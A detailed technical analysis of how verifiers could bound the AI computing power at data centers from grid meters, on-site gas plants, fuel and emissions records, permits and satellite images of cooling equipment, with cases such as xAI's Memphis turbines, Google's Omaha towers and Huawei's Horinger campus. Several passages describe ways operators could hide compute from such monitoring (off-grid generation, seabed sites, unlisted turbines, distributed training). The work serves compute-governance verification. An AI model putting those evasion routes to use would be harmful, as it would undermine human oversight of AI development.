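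The value of 0.663 comes from a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report on US data-center energy use, the closest thing to an official survey. The report relies on a market-research firm's records of installed servers and a model of how they run, not on utility meters. It implies that servers at the largest sites run at full load 48.8 percent of the time and otherwise draw 34.2 percent of full power, for an average of 0.663. Guidi and colleagues now think this value is probably too high for a whole site, because it doesn't account for spare capacity in the building's electrical equipment.

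They checked the central case a second way, multiplying a lower server average of 0.59 by a typical PUE for each region and dividing by 1.3 to allow for design margin. This gave 0.59 overall, with regional values from 0.54 to 0.64. The agreement with 0.58 provides less support than it appears to, because the 1.3 is illustrative and using 1.2 would raise the result to 0.64.

AI sites probably use more of their capacity than the average data center. Guidi and colleagues cite modeling in which AI training centers use 62 to 75 percent of their capacity on average, compared with 48 to 58 percent for conventional centers. If that is right, an AI site's capacity limit would be about 1.3 to 1.6 times its average power use, before the verifier allows for cooling or the type of chip.

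These coefficients cannot tighten the bound for a particular site because they describe averages across many buildings, and the researchers caution against reading the central value as a measurement of any one facility. An operator that fills its building and runs its equipment near full load could approach a coefficient of 1. For a 100-megawatt site, the assumed average draw ranges from 48 megawatts in the lowest scenario to 70 in the highest, and the 22-megawatt difference could power about 17,000 H100s at 1.27 kilowatts each. A year of readings from a tested meter would replace that range with a figure accurate to within about half a megawatt.

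## Sites that generate their own electricity

If a data center has a power plant on its own side of the utility's meter, its computers can use far more power than the meter shows, so the reading is no longer an upper bound. Some sites may have no utility supply. Latitude Media reported that the developer Joule was planning a data center in Utah with 1.3 gigawatts of its own generation, which would run separately from the local grid.

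### The site energy balance

At such a site the verifier has to add up every source of electricity and subtract whatever the site exports or stores:

site load = grid import + on-site generation + battery discharge − grid export − battery charging

The equation holds for power at one moment and for energy over any period. Take a site with a 60-megawatt grid connection, a 150-megawatt gas plant and some batteries. Its flows in June might be:

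| Flow | Energy in June | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Grid import | 28,800 MWh | 40 MW |
| On-site generation | 79,200 MWh | 110 MW |
| Battery discharge | 2,160 MWh | 3 MW |
| Grid export | −3,600 MWh | −5 MW |
| Battery charging | −2,520 MWh | −3.5 MW |
| Site load | 104,040 MWh | 144.5 MW |

At 1.06 kilowatts per H100 and no overhead, the full balance allows 136,000 chips. A verifier who knew only the grid import would calculate a limit of 37,700. The error is larger if the utility reports only the net flow (import minus export), which would give a limit of 33,000 here. A site that exports as much as it imports has a net flow of zero however many chips it runs.

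To set an upper bound on the compute the site could run next month, the verifier needs capacities instead of readings. The connection and the plant can together supply 210 megawatts, enough for 198,000 H100s, and the batteries can add to that for a few hours. Exports don't lower this bound, because the operator can stop selling power and use it on site.

Manufacturers usually rate gas turbines at an air temperature of 15 degrees Celsius, but a turbine can produce perhaps 10 percent more than its rating in freezing weather because cold air is denser. An off-grid site needs spare turbines to keep running while one is under repair. An upper bound has to count the spares, so it may be well above the load the plant normally serves.

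At a declared site, meters on the generators solve most of this problem, but the verifier still has to know about every generator and notice when a new one arrives.

### How much on-site generation there is

Developers build their own plants mainly to save time. A grid connection can take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that developers can get permits for these plants and build them without the approval of utilities or grid operators. A site with its own plant may therefore lack the load studies and connection agreements that a verifier would use at a grid-connected site.

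Earthjustice's *The AI Gas Rush* (2026), a report written with the Better Data Center Project, identifies 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to US data centers, equal to 23 percent of the country's peak demand in 2025. Nine of the proposed projects are 4.5 gigawatts or larger and, if all were built, would be nine of the ten largest power plants in the United States.

Better Data Center Project compiled this count from several existing trackers, then checked permits, news reports and other public disclosures (*Where is "Bring Your Own Power" being built?*, 2026). One of the trackers comes from Cleanview, a market-intelligence firm, and another from the Environmental Integrity Project, whose report *The Power Behind AI* (2026) lists 74 planned plants. Because the counts share data, their rough agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

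Very little of the planned capacity is running. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put operating capacity worldwide at 2 gigawatts in March, using data from the research firm BloombergNEF. Cleanview put operating capacity in the United States at 4.9 gigawatts by October. BloombergNEF's latest count covers only proposals, and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) cautions that the count doesn't predict what developers will build.

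| Count | Date (2026) | Area | Planned | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, in Bloomberg | March | World | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Environmental Integrity Project | July | US | 143 GW | | |
| Cleanview, in Newsroom America | October | US | over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Earthjustice and Better Data Center Project | October | US | 177 GW | | |
| BloombergNEF, in EconoTimes | November | World | 181 GW (165 in the US) | | |

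The 4.9 gigawatts of operating capacity in Cleanview's count is less than 3 percent of the 177 gigawatts, but it could run about 4.6 million H100s if none of the power went to overhead. Cleanview had projected between 5 and 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, depending on delays, so construction had nearly reached the bottom of that range more than a year early.

It is unclear how much of the rest will follow. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants worldwide, told Axios that it is "nearly impossible" to tell a fanciful proposal from a realistic one. Her report, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, covers only six months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dismisses many announcements as baseless and counts only binding equipment orders. It found orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site AI power, about 20 of which came in the second quarter of 2026. Orders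 are better evidence than press releases, but the equipment still has to be delivered and work.

Many companies will use both grid and on-site power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that on-site gas will provide about a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power, or 2.5 gigawatts. Some developers also plan to use a gas plant only until the grid connection arrives. A site that replaced a 200-megawatt gas plant with a 200-megawatt grid connection could draw 400 megawatts from the two together unless someone removed or sealed the plant's generators.

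### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-known example is Colossus, the pair of data centers that Elon Musk's company xAI built around Memphis, Tennessee. The Memphis campus has used dozens of gas turbines since 2024, some without permits. Newsroom America says the campus still faces legal battles. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, reports 35 turbines without permits in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and cites an estimate that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

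xAI also built across the state line. By the account of SemiAnalysis, Tennessee couldn't deliver power on time, while Mississippi allowed xAI to build a plant on the scale of a gigawatt. Earthjustice's *Policymakers are Playing Catch-Up with the AI Data Centers Race* shows turbines on a 114-acre site in Southaven, Mississippi, with more under construction. They power a large xAI data center just to the north in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has sued xAI, accusing it of operating turbines in Mississippi unlawfully, as The Star's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reported in August.

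Adding up the permitted capacity in Shelby County would have left out the turbines without permits, making the upper bound too low. A permit, like a connection agreement, works as a limit only if someone enforces it. A search of Tennessee's records would also have missed the plant in Mississippi. The energy balance has to include all generators cabled directly to the site, even those in another state.

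Even a complete count of turbines gives only a loose limit on compute if their power ratings are unknown. Gas turbines that fit on trailers range from a few megawatts to more than 30, so 35 of them could supply anything from about 100 megawatts to more than a gigawatt. An upper bound would have to assume the larger figure, which is enough for about a million H100s. The model names on a permit application or on the machines themselves would rule out most of that range.

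Thermal images can reveal running turbines that no permit lists, because a running turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to work out when a data center is operating and what power equipment it has. A thermal image can't measure a turbine's output very well, though, and it covers only one moment, so a cold turbine may just be off that day.

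### What permits, fuel and emissions can bound

In the United States, a gas turbine normally needs an air-quality permit, whether it is the main supply or a backup. Epoch AI finds that permit applications often include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Cleanview traced the equipment developers were installing through hundreds of permits and company filings, and found that air permits often list turbine models and capacities. A permit may also cap a plant's running hours, fuel or emissions, which limits how much energy the plant may legally generate in a year.

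Regions that fail federal air-quality standards require stricter permits. The Better Data Center Project found four gas plants proposed just outside one such region, around Dallas and Fort Worth, all within five miles of its boundary. A permit may also omit the customer's name. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* describes how analysts had to piece together clues to link a 7.5-gigawatt plant in Texas to Amazon's data centers.

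Fuel gives a limit that doesn't depend on the operator obeying a permit. A plant can't generate more electricity than the energy in its fuel multiplied by its efficiency:

electricity generated ≤ fuel energy × highest possible efficiency

Suppose the gas plant in the June example converts 35 percent of its fuel energy into electricity. To produce 110 megawatts it burns gas at a rate of 314 megawatts, or about 25 million cubic feet a day. A verifier with access only to the gas meter would get these limits:

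| What the verifier knows about the plant | Highest efficiency | Limit on output | H100s at 1.06 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 204 MW | 193,000 |
| It has only simple-cycle turbines | 45% | 141 MW | 133,000 |
| Its tested efficiency is at most 36% | 36% | 113 MW | 107,000 |

A simple-cycle turbine releases its hot exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam and drive a second turbine. According to Newsroom America, few of the planned on-site plants will be combined-cycle. The verifier can use the lower simple-cycle efficiency only after confirming the design, and even then an operator could later add a steam turbine. The energy figure on a US gas bill is about 11 percent higher than it would be under the convention most turbine makers use for their efficiency ratings. Multiplying the billed energy by the rated efficiency overstates the electricity output, so the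 result is still a valid upper bound.

Pipeline capacity can limit future generation in the same way if the site has no other fuel. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* lists pipeline constraints among the risks for on-site plants, so this limit may sometimes be tighter than the turbines' ratings. A contract to buy gas is weaker evidence, because the operator may burn less than it ordered or buy more from someone else.

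Many US power plants also report their generation and fuel use to the government each month on Form EIA-923. These reports can bound a plant's average output over the month, but they don't show its peak, and the operator supplies the figures. The form has traditionally covered plants with a grid connection, so a fully off-grid site might not have to file it.

Carbon dioxide emissions are a second measure of fuel use. Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat, so a monitor in the exhaust stack provides a check on the gas meter. Nitrogen oxide emissions are much less useful because they depend on the burner and on filters that can remove most of the nitrogen oxides. Two plants with the same nitrogen oxide emissions could differ tenfold in output.

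Analysts often calculate projected emissions from capacity, so the projections aren't independent evidence of it. The Environmental Integrity Project expects the 143 gigawatts of plants in its count to emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is about 0.53 tons per megawatt-hour if every plant ran at full output all year, close to the rate for a simple-cycle turbine. The total is therefore probably the most the plants could emit, rather than a forecast based on how much developers expect to run them.

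Manufacturers' delivery records could offer another check. Caterpillar supplies 33 percent of the on-site market in Cleanview's data, so records from a few manufacturers would cover many of the new plants. They would miss some secondhand machines. NAM's *“Behind-the-Meter” AI Projects Surge in U.S.* mentions turbines that originally served aircraft or cruise ships, as well as generators mounted on trucks.

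For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources that together drew on evidence such as the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. Their estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Because these are estimates, the true value could exceed 190 megawatts.

### Why backup generators don't show the load

Air permits usually list every backup generator at a site, but the generators' total capacity is only a rough guide to the site's power capacity. Epoch AI says operators often size the generators to carry the site's peak load, but sometimes install far less, especially at the largest AI data centers. An operator that can tolerate interruptions to training may back up only the cooling, storage and network equipment. Other operators install more than the load requires, to have spares or to prepare for another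 building.

Two sites with the same 100-megawatt load might have 30 and 120 megawatts of backup capacity. Using backup capacity as an upper limit on load would understate the first site's load by more than a factor of three. The limit would hold at the second site, but only because that site happens to have more backup than load.

The energy balance should also count backup generators as supply. Running 100 megawatts of diesel generators for a day would burn roughly 600,000 liters of fuel, or about 17 large tanker loads. The fuel delivered during a month, plus the fuel already in the tanks, limits how much energy the generators can add that month.

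### Solar power, fuel cells and reactors

Earthjustice and the Better Data Center Project estimate that gas will provide about 80 percent of the energy from dedicated projects planned to start up in the next five years, and renewables less than 20 percent.

Solar power is the easiest source to bound from outside. To supply 100 megawatts around the clock, a sunny site might need 400 megawatts of panels, covering roughly 10 square kilometers, plus about 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries for a 14-hour night. Satellites can measure the panels, and weather records show how much sunlight they received. In 2025, Floodlight's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* reported that a wind or solar farm couldn't run a data center alone because batteries couldn't store enough energy for long enough. At most sites, then, solar output will probably have to be added to electricity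 from gas or the grid.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit very little nitrogen oxide and have no turbine exhaust for a thermal camera to detect, but they still consume gas and release carbon dioxide. The fuel limit therefore still works if the verifier assumes a high enough efficiency. Cleanview gives the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy 14 percent of the market, helped by a large deal with Oracle for a Stargate project in New Mexico. Latitude Media had earlier described what appears to be the same project as running on Siemens and GE turbines. A verifier who relied on the earlier plan would have assumed the wrong efficiency.

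A nuclear reactor would need no monthly fuel deliveries and would emit no combustion exhaust. To supply the 130 megawatts that Scher and Thiergart give for 100,000 H100s, a reactor that turned a third of its heat into electricity would need to produce about 390 megawatts of heat, which is within public estimates for a single reactor on a large aircraft carrier. Naval reactors can run for many years without refueling, so tracking fuel purchases would provide almost no check on such a plant. The reactor would still have to release about 260 megawatts of waste heat, in addition to the heat from the chips. No data center runs on a reactor of this kind, and in 2025 Floodlight put the first new small commercial reactors about a decade away.

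### Does off-grid power defeat monitoring?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe power monitoring as a search through utility records for loads that stay high and flat day and night. They write that hiding from such a search is "relatively straightforward at any scale" because an operator can generate its own power, and that policies encouraging data centers to do so may make it look normal. They add that the search depends on the cooperation of utilities, which a verifier may not get in a hostile country.

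Parshall is less pessimistic about industrial sites that generate their own power. He considers a hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s, drawing about 32 megawatts with cooling, at a refinery, steel mill or similar plant. He assumes the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, since the power use of a smaller host would jump noticeably. Around 50 industrial sites in the United States are large enough, and about half of them generate their own power.

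Such a host could free up 32 megawatts by exporting less electricity or making less of its product. Parshall points out that the grid operator meters exports, the plant reports its generation monthly, and a fall in output would show up in production statistics and emissions reports. In his view, when a site generates its own electricity, the evidence is in the plant's energy balance instead of the utility's meter.

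How well this works depends on how accurately the verifier can predict the host's ordinary consumption. Suppose a chemical plant generates 160 megawatts, exports nothing and needs 128 for its normal work. If the verifier can predict that need to within 10 percent, or about 13 megawatts, it would notice the other 32. It could miss a 10-megawatt cluster, which is about 6,000 H100s on Parshall's figures. Meters on the plant's main circuits would remove most of that uncertainty.

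Neither argument fully rebuts the other. Parshall relies on well-documented US plants and trusted measurements, and his grid-wide analysis excludes off-grid power, so his argument doesn't cover a secret data center with its own purpose-built plant. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret sites, but their objection applies only to utility records, not to the generators' fuel or exhaust. A gas plant with 35 percent efficiency would need about 24 million cubic feet of gas a day to run 100,000 H100s, even before cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say a site of that size would be difficult to hide.

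"At any scale" is therefore too strong if it refers to all evidence of power use. At a declared site, inspectors can meter the generators and include their output in the balance. In a country that refuses access, gas bills and generation reports may be as hard to get as utility records. The verifier would have to rely on what is visible from outside, including the turbines, the pipeline and the cooling plant. The cooling plant has to remove the same heat from the chips wherever their electricity comes from.

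## Estimating capacity from cooling equipment seen by satellite

The site in the June example imported an average of 40 megawatts from the grid, but its cooling equipment had to remove, as heat, almost all of the 144.5 megawatts the site used. The gas plant's waste heat goes up its exhaust stacks, so it doesn't add to the data center's cooling load.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that cooling may best distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings in satellite images. An analyst can estimate a site's heat-rejection capacity from the number and size of its cooling units, and the number of chips from that capacity. The result is normally an estimate, and turning it into an upper bound requires further assumptions.

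### How the equipment gets rid of heat

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air across tubes of warm water, so the water cannot get colder than the air. ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from the main US engineering society for heating and cooling, puts the lowest economical water temperature at about 11 degrees Celsius above the air temperature.

A cooling tower sprays the warm water over a large surface while fans draw air through it. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat from the rest. The tower can't cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that air can reach when water evaporates into it, but it can get within two or three degrees. In dry air, the wet-bulb temperature is far below the ordinary air temperature.

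A chiller works like a refrigerator, so it can make water colder than either of these can.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes what an analyst can see of each in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*:

| Equipment | View from above |
|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Rectangular clusters with a few large round fans, each up to several meters across |
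| Air-cooled chiller | Long boxes with a grid of many small fans, usually distinct only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters |
| Water-cooled chiller | Usually nothing, because it stands indoors and sends its heat to a tower |

One site may have several types of cooling equipment. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Holistic Data Center Design* (2023) describes a supercomputer building in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that switches between them. Dry coolers remove most of the heat when the water returning from the computers is at least two degrees warmer than the outdoor air. The building uses cooling towers next, then chillers. The local air is so dry that towers alone could supply water at 22 degrees in every hour of the year.

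An upper bound for a site with both dry coolers and cooling towers has to add their capacities, since both could run at once. It shouldn't add the capacity of chillers that send their heat to the towers, because that would count the same heat twice.

### Why the rating is not a ceiling

A cooling tower rejects as much heat as the computers put into it. If the load rises, the water leaves the tower warmer, and the load can keep rising until the water is too warm for the chips. A tower's capacity is therefore the most heat it can reject while keeping the water below a chosen temperature in specified weather conditions.

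The US industry standard defines one nominal cooling-tower ton as the heat removed by cooling three gallons of water per minute from 35°C to 29.4°C at a wet-bulb temperature of 25.6°C, which is typical of a humid summer day. This is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or about 4.4 kilowatts. Actual operating conditions can differ a lot from the standard ones.

Weather makes the largest difference. At a fixed fan speed and water flow, the heat a dry cooler rejects is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the entering water and the air. If the cooler is rated with water at 50 degrees and air at 35, a 5-degree day raises that difference from 15 degrees to 45, so the cooler can reject about three times its rating. A similar estimate for a cooling tower uses the heat content of moist air. With water entering at 35 degrees, a fall in wet-bulb temperature from 25.6 to 5 degrees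 roughly doubles the heat the tower can reject. An air-cooled chiller gains less from cold weather because its compressor limits the flow of refrigerant.

In a cold climate, a cooling plant rated at 100 megawatts might handle 200 or 300 megawatts of heat for much of the winter, though the pumps, pipes or electricity supply would probably reach their limits first. A verifier can't treat the rating as an upper limit without knowing which conditions it assumes.

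Water temperature also affects how much heat a tower of a given size can remove. According to Marley, a maker of cooling towers, the more degrees a tower cools the water by, the smaller the tower needed for a given heat load. Engineers class liquid-cooled servers by the warmest water they accept, from 17 degrees up to 45 or more. If an operator replaced servers that need cool water with servers that accept warm water, the same towers could support more chips without any change visible in a satellite image.

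Designers also install spare units so that cooling continues when one fails. If one of seven identical towers is a spare, the planned load is at most six sevenths of their total capacity. An upper bound still has to include the spare, as with transformers.

### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for estimating computing capacity from such images. Its analysts first identify the type of equipment, then count the units and the fans on each. At Stargate Abilene, for example, they identified rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each as air-cooled chillers.

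They then predict each unit's capacity by regression, a statistical fit to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For air-cooled chillers the main input is the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model. Across the equipment types, the inputs include the diameter of the fans and the floor space a unit takes up. Two formulas turn the capacity into power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

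facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead, b in the bounding formula, is the ratio of heat removed to IT power. A site with 20 chillers of 5 megawatts each can remove 100 megawatts of heat. If the overhead is 1.1, its IT power is 91 megawatts, and with a peak PUE of 1.4, its facility power is 127 megawatts. An overhead of 1 gives the upper bound of 100 megawatts of IT power.

The last step is to work out how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI sometimes learns the chip type from company statements. Otherwise it infers the type from its estimates of who bought which chips and when, assuming chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, it would assume Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025.

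### The cooling towers at Omaha

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides one of the best checks on the method. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. At three gallons per minute per ton of cooling, that is 48,160 tons. At 4,396 watts per ton, it is about 212 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

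This shows that the model can predict a tower's nominal rating from a photograph. It is weaker evidence about the heat the building produces, because the permit gives a flow of water, and converting that flow to heat assumes that the water cools by 5.6 degrees in the tower. The same flow would carry 106 megawatts if the water cooled by half as much, and 424 megawatts if it cooled by twice as much.

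Epoch AI estimates the building's IT power at 79 megawatts, 37 percent of the towers' nominal rating of 212 megawatts. Spare towers, a smaller range and room for later equipment could each explain part of the difference. A bound based on the nominal rating would allow 200,000 H100s at 1.06 kilowatts each, while the estimated IT power would support 75,000. In winter, the towers could reject more heat than their nominal rating.

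Satellite images also show when equipment arrived, which can tighten a bound for an earlier date. The second building at Omaha had three cooling towers in July 2024 and looked finished that November. If those towers were the same size as the first seven, their combined rating in July was about 90 megawatts.

Company announcements can be less reliable on dates. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's press releases. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations.

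### How far off the estimates can be

The product specifications behind Epoch AI's model suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on the operating point. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI obtained a true cooling capacity in two cases, and its predictions for both were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value.

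These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and some of the reference values are themselves estimates. Epoch AI's stated error range, within a factor of 1.4 for 80 percent of sites, allows for larger errors than the reference cases show and is probably the better guide to a new site.

For an upper bound, only the underestimates matter. If the model gives 100 megawatts of IT power, the true figure could be higher by these amounts:

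| Basis for the error | True IT power could be | H100s at 1.06 kW |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 100 MW | 94,000 |
| Largest underestimate among the reference cases (77%) | 130 MW | 123,000 |
| Factor of 1.4 | 140 MW | 132,000 |
| Factor of 2, from product specifications | 200 MW | 189,000 |

The third row is not a safe limit, because one site in five falls outside the factor of 1.4. If the estimate is too low for half of those, one site in ten has more power than the limit in that row. Only the last row comes close to a bound, and it still assumes that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly and seen all of it.

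For xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave a capacity of about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite images, so this is not a fully independent check. The report also notes that an image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning. The method therefore estimates how much heat a site could reject, which may be well above what it rejects on a given day.

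Epoch AI's six estimates for Stargate Abilene range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. They include direct reports of the site's power and results from the cooling and chip models. The highest is 1.37 times the lowest, so all six would fit within the factor of 1.4, but the 51-megawatt difference is still enough for 48,000 H100s in each building.

### Misread and missing equipment

The regression can't correct for misidentified equipment. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave a result of 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Evaporation lets a cooling tower reject much more heat than a dry unit of similar size, so mistaking the condensers for towers inflated the total.

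They caught this error because the answer was absurd. On a smaller scale, the same mistake might have produced a believable number. For a verifier, mistaking cooling towers for dry units would be worse, because the bound would be too low and an operator could run more chips than the verifier believed possible. When the type of unit is in doubt, the verifier should assume the one with the higher capacity.

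Some data centers have almost no cooling equipment visible from above. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design. A lack of visible equipment is not evidence of low capacity. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips get more densely packed.

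Capacity is even harder to estimate from satellite images when a site rejects heat into water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that seabed data centers need no chillers or cooling towers and that thermal imaging would probably miss them outside shallow, calm water.

Thermal satellite images may eventually help show which buildings are in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. The satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at 3.5 meters per pixel, fine enough to distinguish a data hall from the buildings around it. The Federation of American Scientists lists this use of thermal imaging as a subject for future research, and nobody has yet shown that such images can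 measure a site's heat output accurately enough to count chips.

Water use is another indicator of the actual load at a site with cooling towers. According to ASHRAE, a tower in typical design conditions evaporates about 1 percent of its flow for every seven degrees of range. At Omaha's nominal rating, that would be about 6.3 million liters a day. In cool weather, more of the heat warms the air directly and the tower evaporates less water for the same load, so low water use in January doesn't show that the chips were idle.

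### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Satellite estimates are most useful in countries where permits and company statements are scarce. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the West and South zones carry many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. In the North zone, one building had only three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. None of this had changed for at least six months. AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

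Guidi and colleagues found that a data center's power capacity is highly correlated with its floor area, but at Horinger an estimate based on area would have missed this difference and given the North zone's buildings about the same capacity as the others.

Four buildings in the West and South zones looked complete and had dense cooling. Their combined IT power was 286 megawatts according to the model. To find out which were running, the analysts looked for water vapor above the towers and for colored "ghosts" around the fans. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation.

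The site's entry in Epoch AI's database, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, gives a timeline:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power added | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (estimated) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 (South) | February 2028 (projected) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

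The first four rows add up to 216 megawatts, not 286, apparently because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. That adjustment is sensible for estimating what is running now, but an upper bound has to use the 286 megawatts because Huawei could fill the empty racks without adding outdoor equipment. The bound also has to include the few cooling units in the North zone.

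To convert power into a chip count, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between a chip's sale and its first use. They estimated that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They rate a 910C at about 0.76 H100-equivalents. Their total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

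To check whether Huawei could have supplied so many chips, they compared the total with its sales. They estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11 percent of them. That share is plausible, but the check isn't independent, because the sales estimates also determined the chip mix.

### Separating the megawatts from the chips

The interval for Horinger combines uncertainty about its power with uncertainty about the hardware using that power. If the errors are log-normal, a factor of 1.4 in power at 80 percent confidence corresponds to about 1.5 at 90 percent. The power error alone would give a range of roughly 53,000 to 125,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the published interval must come from other uncertainties, such as the chip type, the chips' speed and the share of racks in use.

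The published interval also takes for granted that the chips are Huawei's. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculate that Huawei's large 910C system does 2.6 times less computation per watt than Nvidia's GB200 system. US export controls make a building full of GB200s in Inner Mongolia unlikely, but cooling equipment gives no evidence either way. For a verifier who couldn't rule it out, the estimate would grow as follows:

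| Assumption | H100-equivalents | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate: three buildings, 170 MW, Huawei chips | 81,000 | |
| Four buildings at the full 286 MW | 136,000 | × 1.68 |
| True IT power 1.4 times the estimate | 191,000 | × 1.40 |
| Nvidia GB200 systems in place of Huawei's | 496,000 | × 2.60 |

The final figure is about six times the estimate, and the largest single increase, a factor of 2.6, comes from the chip type. Removing that factor requires evidence about the chips from sales records, company documents or an inspection. Better images would mainly reduce the factor of 1.4. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips and their power use are hard to determine from satellite images. The Omaha and Abilene cases are encouraging for estimating power use, but the objection still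 holds for chip type.

Newer chips don't always raise the limit on how much computing a given amount of power can support. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to hold Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch's projection implies about 3.6 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 in the three working buildings. A verifier who assumed that Building 6 followed the general trend toward greater efficiency would overstate its computing capacity.

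### How much of the world's AI computing the database covers

The cooling method applies only to sites that someone has found. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that Epoch AI's database covered 13 large US sites at launch, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of the computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By November 18, 2026, the database tracked 96 sites, 76 of them operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

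The interval is wide partly because the total is itself estimated from chip sales. The missing share isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and began with the United States. It finds many sites through news reports and company announcements before looking at any images, so an unannounced site is less likely to appear.

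Epoch AI also warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts are missing and could add up to a significant amount of computing. For most of these, the need to search every industrial district is a bigger obstacle than image quality, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling towers to reveal a site of about 10 megawatts.

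## Chips spread over many small sites

Every limit so far applies to a single site. Adding up the limits for all known sites gives a limit on total compute only if the list of sites is complete. An AI developer may not need a large building. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training across separated sites would work over 100-megabit internet connections, at about three times the cost of a single cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such training keeps scaling up, large training runs could become harder to detect by physical means within a decade.

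National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal chips spread over many small sites. Parshall cites an estimate that Britain's annual figure for distribution losses is uncertain by 0.15 to 0.3 percent of all the electricity distributed. Applied to the roughly 4,500 terawatt-hours the United States uses each year, the low end of that range is an average of 770 megawatts, enough to run and cool about 480,000 H100s.

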